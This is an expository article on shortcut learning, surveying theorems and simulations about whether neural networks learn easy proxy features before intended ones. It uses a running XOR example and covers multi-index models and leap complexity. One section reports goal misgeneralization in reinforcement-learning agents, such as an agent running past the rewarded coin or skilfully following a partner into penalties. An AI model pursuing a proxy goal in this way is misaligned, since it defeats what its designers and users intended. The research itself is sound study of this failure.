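# Do neural networks learn easy proxy features before the intended ones? Theory and evidence

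## Proxy features, intended features and what it means to learn one first

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a trained neural network scores well by relying on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer, then makes mistakes on inputs where it doesn't. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected cases from across the field in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Image classifiers that recognised cows on grass missed them on beaches. A network that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to tell hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and it did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

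In their simplest example, an artificial one, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all distinguished stars from moons in the training pictures, and nothing in the pictures marked shape as the rule the designers intended.

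The case is more puzzling when the cue is good but imperfect. Some training examples contradict it, so a network that relies on it gets those examples wrong, and a better rule is available. Whether and when training finds that rule depends on how networks learn.

The label is the correct answer attached to an example. The **intended feature**, also called the core or signal feature, is the property of the input that determines the label. A **proxy feature**, also called a spurious or shortcut feature, agrees with the label on most training examples but does not determine it. Examples on which the proxy and label agree form the **majority group**, and those on which they disagree form the **minority group**. The **minority share**, written ρ, is the fraction of training examples in the minority group. With two equally common labels, the proxy predicts the label perfectly when ρ = 0 and no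 better than chance when ρ = ½.

A network can have high average accuracy and still do badly on a small group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to classify the bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background is the proxy. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so ρ is about 5%. They split the images into four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background, and reported **worst-group accuracy**, the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. A network trained in the standard way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was hair colour and the proxy was gender, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

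### A running example

It is hard to prove theorems about photographs, so most of the theory uses artificial inputs. In one simulation from *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), each input has 100 coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two coordinates differ and −1 when they match. This function is called exclusive-or, or XOR. The third coordinate, x₃, equals the label on 90% of training examples, so ρ = 0.1. The other 97 coordinates are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1.

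A thousand training examples would divide up, on average, like this:

| | x₃ = +1 | x₃ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| label +1 | 450 | 50 |
| label −1 | 50 | 450 |

The rule "answer x₃" gets all 900 majority examples right, so its accuracy over the full thousand is 90%. On the 100 minority examples, x₃ is by definition the opposite of the label, so the rule gets every one wrong. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, well below chance. The rule "answer −x₁x₂" scores 100% on both groups.

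A learner that looks for single coordinates related to the label will find x₃ at once but will not detect x₁ or x₂. The product of x₃ and the label, averaged over the examples, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, or 1 − 2ρ in general. For x₁ and x₂ the same average is zero, because each on its own matches the label exactly half the time. The intended feature exists only in the pair, which is one of 4,950 pairs among the 100 coordinates.

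### Networks, directions and gradient descent

The theorems mostly concern two-layer networks. Such a network has a number p of hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input coordinate by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum on if it is positive or zero if it is not (an operation called ReLU). The network then scales each neuron's result by an output weight and averages them:

f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

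Here wⱼ is the list of neuron j's input weights and aⱼ is its output weight. The sign of f(x) is the network's answer.

A network this simple can compute either rule. Two ReLU neurons are enough for the proxy, and four are enough for the intended feature, since −x₁x₂ equals ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|) and each absolute value takes two neurons. Any preference for x₃ in the running example therefore has to come from training rather than from limited capacity.

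A neuron's 100 weights describe an arrow in 100-dimensional space, and a **direction** in input space is such an arrow with its length ignored. The neuron responds only to the part of the input along its direction. The useful direction for the proxy is the x₃ axis, and the useful directions for the intended feature are x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. A neuron's **overlap** with a direction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they line up and 0 when they are perpendicular. Weights start out random, and two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1/√d for d coordinates. That is 0.1 for 100 coordinates and 0.01 for 10,000.

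Statisticians call a target of this kind a **multi-index model**. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, define it as a model in which the expected label is g(Lx), where L projects the high-dimensional input x onto a few hidden directions and g combines the projections. The label in the running example has two hidden directions out of a hundred. In geometric terms, a network learns a feature when some neurons' overlap with the feature's directions grows from nearly zero to a substantial value. The number of examples this takes depends on the target, and theorists measure the difficulty with the information exponent and the leap complexity.

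Gradient descent trains a network to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step, the algorithm computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this change from a small batch of examples. In **online SGD**, every batch contains only new examples, so the number of examples used is the number of steps times the batch size. For example, a run of 500 steps with batches of 5,000 uses 2.5 million examples.

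That convention lets theorists treat training time and data as one quantity. It also avoids mistaking memorisation for learning the intended feature. On a fixed dataset, a network can memorise the minority examples, and the standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds did something close to that. It classified 100% of the training images correctly, including every bird on the wrong background, but only 60.0% of new images from its worst group. High accuracy on minority examples the network has trained on is therefore weak evidence that it has learned the intended feature. Under online SGD, each new batch provides a fair test before the network trains on it.

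### Order, slowdown and persistence

People who say that networks "prefer" easy features may mean any of three things:

- **Order:** the network learns the proxy before the intended feature.
- **Slowdown:** the proxy delays the intended feature, or blocks it altogether.
- **Persistence:** the network keeps the proxy after it has learned the intended feature.

These are separate claims. A network could learn x₃ early, learn the XOR as soon as it would have anyway, and then drop x₃. The claim about order would then be true and the other two false. The claims also need different measurements. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, report on each separately, using artificial data much like the running example. (Their λ is the majority share, 1 − ρ, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar's λ is ρ.) Their basic measure is the correlation between the network's answer and a feature, computed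 by averaging the product of the two over balanced data, where proxy and label are unrelated. A network whose answer always equals x₃ has correlation 1 with the proxy and 0 with the intended feature.

One can test the order by plotting both correlations during training and seeing which passes a given level sooner. If the two curves rise together, the answer depends on the level chosen.

Testing for slowdown requires a second training run with the same network, step size and intended feature, but with ρ = ½ so that x₃ becomes one more coin flip. The test compares how long the network takes to learn the intended feature in each run, which Qiu and colleagues measure as the training time until that feature's correlation reaches 0.95. The second run is needed because the network would learn the XOR later than x₃ even if the two never interacted, since no single coordinate predicts the XOR. Learning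 the intended feature late is therefore evidence of order, but not of slowdown. Blocking is even harder to establish by experiment, because a finite run can show only that the network failed to learn the intended feature in a training time that would have been enough without the proxy.

A proxy can persist even when accuracy is perfect. Suppose training ends with a network whose output is 3y + x₃. Its worst-group accuracy is 100%, but x₃ still affects the output, which has size 4 on the majority group and only 2 on the minority group. If noise or an unfamiliar input shrank the first term from size 3 to below 1, the network would get every minority example wrong again. We can detect this dependence by flipping x₃, leaving the other 99 coordinates unchanged, and measuring how much the output changes.

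### Represented or used

"Learned" is also ambiguous because a network's hidden layer may carry information about a feature that its output ignores. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measure this information with **decoded accuracy**. They freeze the trained network, fit a new last layer to data in which all groups are equally common, and measure the new classifier's worst-group accuracy. This is a form of linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal activations (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

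The two measurements can give very different results. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked two small pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the proxy and a harder picture below as the intended feature. When the proxy was perfect (ρ = 0), the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Refitting the last layer still recovered the intended feature well when the lower picture was a 7 or 9, or a coat or dress, but not when it was a car or truck, the hardest pair. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov and colleagues also found that the gains from group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group, came largely from weighting existing features better in the last layer. The features were hardly better than those from standard training.

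Networks do not always represent the intended feature. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave a network an easy feature and a hard, XOR-like one that was right 90% of the time. The network relied on the easy feature even when that feature was right only 80% of the time, and a decoder could reliably recover the hard feature only in the conditions where the network was using it.

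Decoding also needs the untrained network as a baseline, and only improvement over that baseline counts as learning. Hermann and Lampinen could decode an object's colour perfectly from the upper layers of untrained image networks. In the running example, a refitted last layer could likewise recover x₁x₂ before the first step of gradient descent, given enough random neurons.

A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that can be decoded from information that later computation uses, and cites earlier work in which probe accuracy did not track how much a property affected a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that an accurate probe may be detecting a quirk of the task's format. To show that the network uses a feature, one has to change the feature and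 observe the output. With images, even this test can mislead, because removing one feature can introduce another. Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the top digit to remove the proxy, but noted that a blank is not neutral because it resembles a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0. Flipping x₃ has no such side effect, which is a good reason to begin with artificial data.

Claims about order, slowdown and persistence can each hold for the features a network represents but not for the features it uses. For example, a proxy may remain fully decodable long after it has stopped affecting any of the network's answers.

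### When the learner is an agent

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a proxy goal that matched the intended one in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In one of them, an agent in the video game CoinRun ran past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching.

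Goal misgeneralization closely resembles shortcut learning. Something that was correlated with reward in training stops being correlated with it later, although the training signal was correct throughout. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the agent's reward, which is a counterpart to ρ. When such levels are rare, an agent that always pursues the proxy still scores close to the maximum. They say the two problems differ in what the shortcut replaces, which is a rule for getting from input to answer in shortcut learning and the reward function the agent behaves as if it were maximising in goal misgeneralization.

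The definition also requires competence, which has no obvious equivalent in a classifier. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) require that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting while its behaviour fits some other goal. They do not require reinforcement learning or any representation of a goal inside the model. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was turned upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of capability. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed skilfully and collected repeated penalties, ending far below the score of 0 or 1 that random movement would usually have earned.

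## Theorems on the order in which networks find directions

Showing that a proxy delays the intended feature requires knowing how long the network would take to learn that feature without the proxy. Theorists have worked out much of this baseline for multi-index models. In these models, some directions take far longer to find than others, and the gap widens as the number of input coordinates grows.

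In the formula g(Lx) for the expected label, the input x has d coordinates and L is a matrix with r rows, where r is the smallest number for which such a g exists. The rows are the hidden directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The input's hidden coordinates, z₁ to zᵣ, are the entries of z = Lx. The theorems mostly keep r fixed or small while d grows. Bruna and Hsu note that a brute-force search over candidate subspaces would need only a number of examples roughly proportional to d. But the search would take far too long, so the interesting question is how many examples a practical method such as gradient descent needs.

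### Writing the target as a sum of terms

The answer depends on how the target splits into simple terms, and the right way to split it depends on the inputs.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, meaning that each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The building blocks are then the Hermite polynomials. The first four are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z and He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. For several variables, one multiplies them together. If we take any two different building blocks and average their product over the inputs, we get zero, so each term of the expansion captures something that the others miss. Take g = z₁²z₂, which looks like a single term of degree 3. Its **Hermite expansion** has two terms:

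z₁²z₂ = He₁(z₂) + He₂(z₁)He₁(z₂)

The first of these has degree 1. It arises because z₁² is never negative, so the target always has the same sign as z₂, and z₂ alone is a useful predictor.

For inputs of ±1, the square of every coordinate is 1, so any target can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of products of distinct coordinates. This is the target's **Fourier expansion**. The function AND, which is +1 when z₁ and z₂ are both +1 and −1 otherwise, equals ½(−1 + z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂). The XOR from the running example is −z₁z₂. AND therefore has a degree-1 term for each coordinate, while XOR has none.

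### How long one direction takes

Consider a target with a single hidden direction, y = g(z), and a neuron that applies the same g along its own direction. Let m be the neuron's overlap with the hidden direction. Bruna and Hsu show that the average product of the neuron's output and the target is, apart from a constant,

α₁²m + α₂²m² + α₃²m³ + …

where αⱼ is the coefficient of the degree-j term in the Hermite expansion of g (with each polynomial scaled to have a mean square of 1). Training starts with m at about 1/√d. At that size each power of m is much smaller than the one before, so the lowest-degree term that isn't zero dominates the sum. Its degree, k, is the **information exponent**.

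The slope of mᵏ, which is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹, pushes the neuron toward the hidden direction. For k = 1, the push has full strength from the start. For k = 2, it is proportional to the overlap m, so the overlap grows exponentially. For k = 3, it is proportional to m², so with 100 coordinates and a starting overlap of 0.1, the first push is about a hundred times weaker than for k = 1.

To turn this into a number of examples, we also have to account for noise, since online SGD estimates the push from a few examples at a time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, sketch the calculation for T steps of size η, with one new example per step:

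1. The random parts of the updates accumulate like a random walk, to about η√T. This must stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d, or noise will swamp the signal. So η can be at most about 1/√(dT).
2. For k ≥ 3, the steady push carries m from 1/√d to a substantial value only if ηT reaches about d^((k−2)/2).
3. Substituting the largest allowed η gives √(T/d) ≥ d^((k−2)/2), which means that T must be at least about dᵏ⁻¹.

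Bruna and Hsu credit the rigorous version to Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath in 2021. The number of examples needed for **weak recovery** scales as d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2, and dᵏ⁻¹ for k ≥ 3. Weak recovery is the point at which the overlap passes a level, such as 0.5, that stays fixed as d grows.

| k | Example of g(z) | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² | 460 | 6,900 |
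| 3 | z³ − 3z | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they are only a guide to relative difficulty. The function z³ has exponent 1 because it equals He₃(z) + 3He₁(z). Subtracting 3z removes the degree-1 term, and when d is 100, the same direction then takes about a hundred times longer to find.

The 2021 analysis used very small steps and kept the neuron's weights at a fixed length. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved a lower bound for standard SGD without either restriction. With Gaussian inputs and one new example per step, SGD needs at least about dᵏ⁻¹ examples (or d, when k = 1) to make real progress. The proof relies on the fact that every update to a neuron's weights is a multiple of the current input. If those multiples carry almost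 no information about the target, the weights follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and the overlap stays near 1/√d.

The result also covers deep networks, provided that rare, enormous gradients do not dominate training. It uses the correlation loss, which rewards the product of output and label and is easier to analyse than squared error. The result bounds only the time until the network finds its first direction, which is an important gap for questions of order. If a target has one easy direction and one hard one, then k = 1, and the bound does not show when the network finds the hard one.

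### Several directions and the leap

Abbe and colleagues introduced **leap complexity** to cover the whole of training. In any ordering of the target's terms, each term adds some number of coordinates that did not appear in earlier terms. The leap complexity is the largest of these numbers, minimized over all orderings. For Gaussian inputs, a new coordinate counts as many times as its degree, so He₃(z₁) has leap 3, which equals its information exponent.

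A **staircase function** is a target in which each term adds one coordinate to the term before, such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, so its leap is 1. The target z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 4 because its only term introduces four coordinates at once. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about d^(leap−1) examples, or about d when the leap is 1.

| Target (±1 inputs) | New coordinates, in the best order | Leap | Conjectured examples for online SGD | Examples for fixed-feature methods |
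|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | d | d⁴ |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2, 2 | 2 | d, with log factors | d⁴ |
| z₁ + z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 3 | 3 | d² | d³ |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | d³ | d⁴ |

The last column is for kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. The resources they need depend on the highest degree in the target, and having easier terms in the target does not reduce them.

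The staircase is so much easier because learning each coordinate increases the gradient for the next. For a term such as z₁z₂z₃z₄, the gradient on a neuron's z₁ weight is proportional to the product of its weights on z₂, z₃ and z₄. With 100 coordinates, each of those weights starts at about 0.1, so the product is about 0.001. In the staircase, the term z₁ gives the first weight a gradient without these small factors. Once that weight is large, the term z₁z₂ gives the second weight a large gradient too, and so on for the later coordinates.

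An easy term helps with a harder one only if the two share a coordinate, which is why z₁ does nothing for z₂z₃z₄ in the third row. (Correlation between easy and hard features in the inputs can also help, by a different mechanism.)

The XOR in the running example has leap 2, so it should not be much slower to learn than a single coordinate. According to Bruna and Hsu, Glasgow proved in 2023 that a two-layer network trained by ordinary mini-batch SGD, with both layers learning together, learns the XOR of two coordinates from about d examples, up to log factors. If adding x₃ made the XOR take vastly longer than that to learn, the difficulty of XOR would not fully explain the delay.

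### Plateaus and sudden drops

Abbe and colleagues illustrated the process with a simulation on 100 coordinates of ±1. The target was

z₁ + z₁z₂⋯z₅ + z₁z₂⋯z₉ + z₁z₂⋯z₁₄

and the network had 300 neurons. The terms introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates. The test error fell in stages, with long flat stretches between the drops. The network picked up z₁ after roughly d steps, the next two groups of four coordinates after waits of about d³ each, and the last five after about d⁴.

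During each flat stretch, the network is near a saddle point, where the loss has almost no slope but is not at a minimum. The network has fitted every term it can reach, and the gradient toward the next group of coordinates is still tiny. This gradient grows slowly until the weights on those coordinates become large. Then the error falls quickly and the network settles near another saddle. Theorists call this pattern **saddle-to-saddle dynamics**.

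Abbe and colleagues show that, for a target with a single term, the hidden layer of a sufficiently narrow network does not yet contain the feature during the plateau, as measured by decoded accuracy. If training of the hidden layer stops slightly too early, no choice of output weights can fit the target appreciably better than a constant. So the plateau does not occur because the output fails to use a feature already in the hidden layer.

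Their theorems cover a narrower setting than the simulation. They proved that a two-layer network with a smooth activation learns coordinates sequentially when the inputs are Gaussian. The proof assumes that the hidden layer is trained before the output layer, with an extra step that stops the weights from growing too large. It also assumes that each term of the target contains the one before and introduces a leap of at least 2. The simulation had ±1 inputs, trained both layers at once and started with a leap of 1, so it supports the broader conjecture but isn't covered by the theorems.

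The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any depth and allows for rare exceptions. One exception is the function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃, which has leap 1. Its three coordinates are interchangeable, so early training increases their weights equally and the neurons line up with z₁ + z₂ + z₃. Separating the coordinates then takes much longer than expected for a function with leap 1.

Abbe and colleagues also gave partial evidence that the conjectured training time is unavoidable. They proved that the leap controls the time needed by any method that uses the data only through noisy averages of the label times some function of the input. Such methods are a reasonable but inexact model of gradient descent.

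### Reusing examples can change the order

Real training goes over the same data many times, which can make some directions much faster to find. In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) studied a version of online SGD that takes two gradient steps on each example instead of one. In one simulation, the target was x₁ + He₃(x₂), with Gaussian inputs of d coordinates. Online SGD found the first direction in about d steps but needed about d² for the second. With repeated examples, the network found both in about d steps. For d = 100, that reduces the time to find the second direction from 10,000 steps to 100, ignoring constants.

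Training on the same example twice can let a network pick up correlations with y² or y³, where y is the label. The first update to a neuron's weights w is proportional to y·σ′(w·x)·x, where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. This adds a multiple of x, of order 1/d, to the weights. When the same x is used again, the neuron's input w·x has changed by that multiple times the squared length of x, which is about d. The 1/d and the d cancel, so the input has shifted by a substantial amount that depends on y. The slope in the second update therefore also depends on y, and the update is no longer proportional to y.

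For y = He₃(z), those correlations make the direction easy to find. Online SGD gets so little signal because the average of y·z is 0, but the average of y³·z is 324.

A second measure of difficulty, the **generative exponent**, is the lowest degree at which some transformation of the label, such as y³, correlates with the hidden direction. It is never larger than the information exponent. Arnaboldi and colleagues proved that for a polynomial of one hidden direction, it is 2 if the polynomial is even (unchanged when z becomes −z) and 1 otherwise. Their algorithm therefore achieves weak recovery for every such polynomial with about d examples, up to log factors. They expect ordinary training over several epochs to benefit in the same way, but their theorems cover only immediate repetition.

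Some targets stay hard even when examples are reused. With Gaussian inputs, x₁x₂x₃ has information exponent 3, and reusing examples reduces the time needed to learn it from about d² to d log d. The closely related parity sign(x₁x₂x₃) does not get this speedup, because its label takes only two values and any transformation of a two-valued label just rescales and shifts it. The same is true of every two-class task, so the generative exponent equals the information exponent and this particular shortcut is unavailable.

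A network can still learn a parity if the target forms a staircase, in which learning one direction makes the others easier to learn. In simulations with the target He₄(z₁) + sign(z₁z₂z₃), Arnaboldi and colleagues found that repeating data let the network learn z₁ in about d log d steps, then z₂ and z₃ in about as many again. Online SGD cannot use this staircase because He₄(z₁), the term it must learn first, is itself hard. An order proved for online SGD may therefore not hold for the same network trained over several epochs, or with a different optimiser such as Muon.

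### How few examples are enough

If the order depends on the algorithm, it is useful to know how few examples any fast algorithm could need. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) studied this for Gaussian inputs in *The Generative Leap*. Once an algorithm has found some of the hidden directions, it can treat the input's coordinates along them as part of the label and look for the next lowest-degree correlation. The largest degree this process requires is the **generative leap**, k*. They gave an algorithm that recovers all the hidden directions from about d^(k*/2) examples, or d if that is larger. They also proved that no test based on low-degree polynomials of the data can work with substantially fewer examples. Theorists regard this as strong evidence that no fast, noise-tolerant method can either.

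A parity of r coordinates has k* = r, while polynomials, intersections of half-spaces and ReLU networks of any depth have k* of at most 2. When k* is higher than 2, applying an arbitrary linear transformation to the hidden coordinates lowers it to 2 or below in almost every case. Parities of three or more coordinates, a common choice of hard feature in artificial data, are unusually hard by this measure.

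Damian and colleagues' algorithm is not a neural network, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a two-layer network can also learn a broad class of polynomial targets from about d examples. They train the hidden layer first. Early in training, each gradient step roughly multiplies a neuron's weights by a fixed matrix, which stretches them more along the hidden directions than along the rest.

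This works only if training of the hidden layer stops at the right time. If it stops too soon, noise still obscures the hidden directions. If it goes on too long, every neuron turns toward the direction with the largest stretch and the network loses the others. If the matrix stretches one hidden direction 25% more than another at every step, the first gains on the second by a factor of about 800 in 30 steps. So a strong direction can keep the network from learning a weak one even when the two are uncorrelated. The effect is probably milder in ordinary training, where the output layer learns at the same time and the error from the strong direction shrinks as the network fits it. The theorem excludes targets that a network can learn only in stages, so it does not cover the staircases for which order matters most.

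Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied gradient descent that uses all the examples at every step, with the number of examples a fixed multiple of d. They divided the hidden directions into easy and hard. A set of directions is hard if the average input along them is zero even when we know the label and all the other hidden coordinates. For example, if y is a typical symmetric function of z₁ and z₂, the direction z₁ + z₂ is easy and z₁ − z₂ is hard. Earlier work had shown that networks can learn the easy directions in a number of steps that does not grow with d. Montanari and Wang proved that after any fixed number of steps, the weights are still almost perpendicular to the hard directions.

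The loss surface comes to curve downward along a hard direction, where gradient descent can follow it, only if there are enough examples per coordinate. For a single neuron learning y = z², the paper puts the threshold at about 6 examples per coordinate, compared with 0.5 for the best fast algorithms. Its simulations matched the prediction.

Just above the threshold, the downward curve is slight, so learning is slow. In one run with 5,000 coordinates and 17.5 examples per coordinate, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its starting value. The neuron turned toward the hidden direction only much later, closing the gap between the two losses. Researchers call this pattern grokking.

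The result on curvature is proved for a fixed number of steps. The claim that this curvature determines what the network eventually learns rests on a heuristic argument and the simulations. If that claim is right, too little data can prevent a network from ever learning a direction it would otherwise learn late, even when no proxy is involved. An experiment on slowdown would then need a control run with the same number of examples.

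### When neurons interact

Most of these proofs simplify the problem by keeping the network's output close to zero early in training, so each neuron responds to the target and hardly at all to what the other neurons have learned. This is a serious limitation for a theory of shortcuts, because a proxy could slow the learning of the intended feature by changing the error that remains for other neurons to fit.

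In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed the simplification for one family of targets. Each target is a sum of r identical even functions, one for each of r perpendicular hidden directions. The weights start at their standard size, and the network trains on squared error. The authors proved that the network still fits lower-degree terms first. It starts with the target's average value, then fits the degree-2 terms, which identify the subspace containing the hidden directions but not the individual directions. Last, it fits the terms of degree 4 and above, which identify each direction. In suitable time units, and up to log factors, the three stages finish at about 1/r, 1 and r.

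The mechanism differs from that in the earlier proofs. Once the network has fitted the average, the sum of its squared weights stays roughly constant, so some weights can grow only if others shrink. Weight moves first from irrelevant directions into the hidden subspace, and then from neurons that point between the hidden directions to neurons that line up with one of them. The proof needs a slightly modified training rule and more than d³ examples. In a simulation with 100 coordinates, 20 hidden directions and 50,000 examples, plain gradient descent went through the same stages.

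Networks therefore still find directions in order when their neurons interact, at least for these targets. But all the hidden directions belong to the intended target and are equally useful, so the competition is between better and worse ways of representing a single rule.

### Independent inputs

All of these theorems assume that the input coordinates are independent, with each either drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution or set to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Theorists usually call such inputs isotropic, meaning that the data spread equally in every direction. Bruna and Hsu cite results that tolerate small departures from the Gaussian case, and Abbe and colleagues list other input distributions as future work.

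Independence makes the different terms of an expansion uncorrelated, so a term's degree shows how difficult it is. It also makes the output of a neuron perpendicular to every hidden direction unrelated to the label. Such a neuron doesn't help prediction, so the network can reduce its error only by finding the hidden directions. Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound relies on this, because it is why a small overlap with those directions gives a weak gradient.

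The running example violates the assumption because x₃ is not independent of the pair (x₁, x₂). The average of x₃ times −x₁x₂ is 0.8. This dependence is easy to miss because x₃ is uncorrelated with x₁ and x₂ individually, and the data spread out equally in every direction. The target is −x₁x₂, which has leap 2 and no term containing x₃. A neuron that points along x₃ is perpendicular to both hidden directions, but its output usually matches the label, so gradient descent pushes weights toward x₃ at nearly full strength from the first step, as it would for a direction with exponent 1.

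So the theory of independent inputs gives a good reason to expect the network to learn x₃ first. It does not establish what happens to the push toward x₁ and x₂ once the network has fitted x₃ and its error on 90% of the examples is small.

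## Theorems and simulations in which a proxy competes with the intended feature

In the running example, x₃ does not help determine the label. It receives gradient only because it is correlated with the intended feature in the training inputs, so a theory of proxies has to model that correlation and its effect on training.

Qiu and colleagues treat the training data as a mixture. A fraction 2ρ of the examples come from balanced data, in which the proxy is a coin flip. In the remaining 1 − 2ρ, proxy and label always agree. With ρ = 0.1, the balanced part is 20% of the data, and half of it, or 10% of the total, contradicts the proxy. They show that the average of the label times any product of coordinates is the same as it would be for independent inputs and, in the running example, the target

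−x₁x₂ + (1 − 2ρ)x₃

While the network's output is close to zero, these averages determine the gradient. Training therefore starts as if the label were the sum of an easy term and a harder one.

The two cases are similar only until the network has fitted x₃. If the inputs were independent, the network would still have all of −x₁x₂ to learn. Here x₃ already gives the right answer on 90% of the examples, so fitting it removes most of the error that the XOR could have removed.

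### The first gradient step

A parity is a product of coordinates, so the XOR is a parity of two coordinates with its sign reversed. Qiu and colleagues considered a proxy that is the parity of a few coordinates and an intended feature that is the parity of a larger number of other coordinates. They extended a calculation for a single parity from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) to compare how strongly the first gradient step favours each feature.

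Take a ReLU neuron whose d weights all start at 1, with d odd:

1. The neuron is active when most of the coordinates are +1. Its slope is therefore ½ + ½Maj(x), where Maj(x) is the majority vote of the coordinates, either +1 or −1.
2. The push on the weight of xᵢ is proportional to the average of y·xᵢ times this slope.
3. Suppose y is a parity of k coordinates. If xᵢ is one of them, y·xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1, because xᵢ² = 1. If not, y·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 coordinates.
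4. The push is therefore half of a coefficient in the Fourier expansion of the majority vote. The coefficient has degree k − 1 for the relevant coordinates and k + 1 for the rest.

The network can pick out the relevant coordinates because these two coefficients differ. Let Mⱼ be the size of the coefficient of degree j. When k is even, the two coefficients have opposite signs, and the gap between relevant and irrelevant coordinates is ½(Mₖ₋₁ + Mₖ₊₁). The majority vote has no terms of even degree, so this neuron gives no gap for k = 3, 5 and so on, which is why the lemma covers only parities of even degree. For a proxy, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ.

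Consider a proxy of degree 2 and an intended feature of degree 4, with 101 coordinates. The coefficients are M₁ ≈ 0.08, M₃ ≈ 0.0008 and M₅ ≈ 0.000025. At ρ = 0.1, the gap is about 0.032 for the proxy and 0.0004 for the intended feature, a ratio of 78. For these two degrees, Barak and colleagues' formula for the coefficients makes the ratio exactly (1 − 2ρ)(d − 4). The proxy therefore has the larger gap whenever

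1 − 2ρ > 1/(d − 4)

With 101 coordinates, this means any ρ below about 0.495. A proxy that agrees with the label on 51% of the examples would still get the stronger push.

The threshold is much stricter when the two features are similar in difficulty and there are few irrelevant coordinates. With 21 coordinates, a proxy of degree 8 and an intended feature of degree 10, the same formulas put it at about ρ = 0.18. (Qiu and colleagues suggest that a threshold of this kind may partly explain why, in their experiments, a weak proxy did little harm.)

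The proxy in the running example is a single coordinate, and its push comes from the constant ½ in the neuron's slope. This push is ½(1 − 2ρ), or 0.4 at ρ = 0.1, while the XOR's gap is ½(M₁ + M₃), or about 0.04. The proxy's initial push is therefore about ten times the XOR's gap, and this ratio grows like √d because M₁ shrinks like 1/√d.

A large initial gradient toward a feature does not guarantee that the network will learn it. Qiu and colleagues simplify the training to guarantee that the network learns the proxy. They train the hidden layer with one large step, remove the weights whose gradients fall below a threshold, and then train the output layer. The trained network uses only the proxy.

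### How a fitted proxy slows the intended feature

These results use the logistic loss. An example's **margin** is its label times the network's output, which is positive when the answer is right. Under this loss, the network gives the correct label probability φ(margin), where φ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and the loss is −log φ(margin). Differentiating shows that each example pushes on the weights with strength φ(−margin), the probability given to the wrong label. This strength is ½ when the network is undecided, near 0 when it is confidently right, and near 1 when it is badly wrong.

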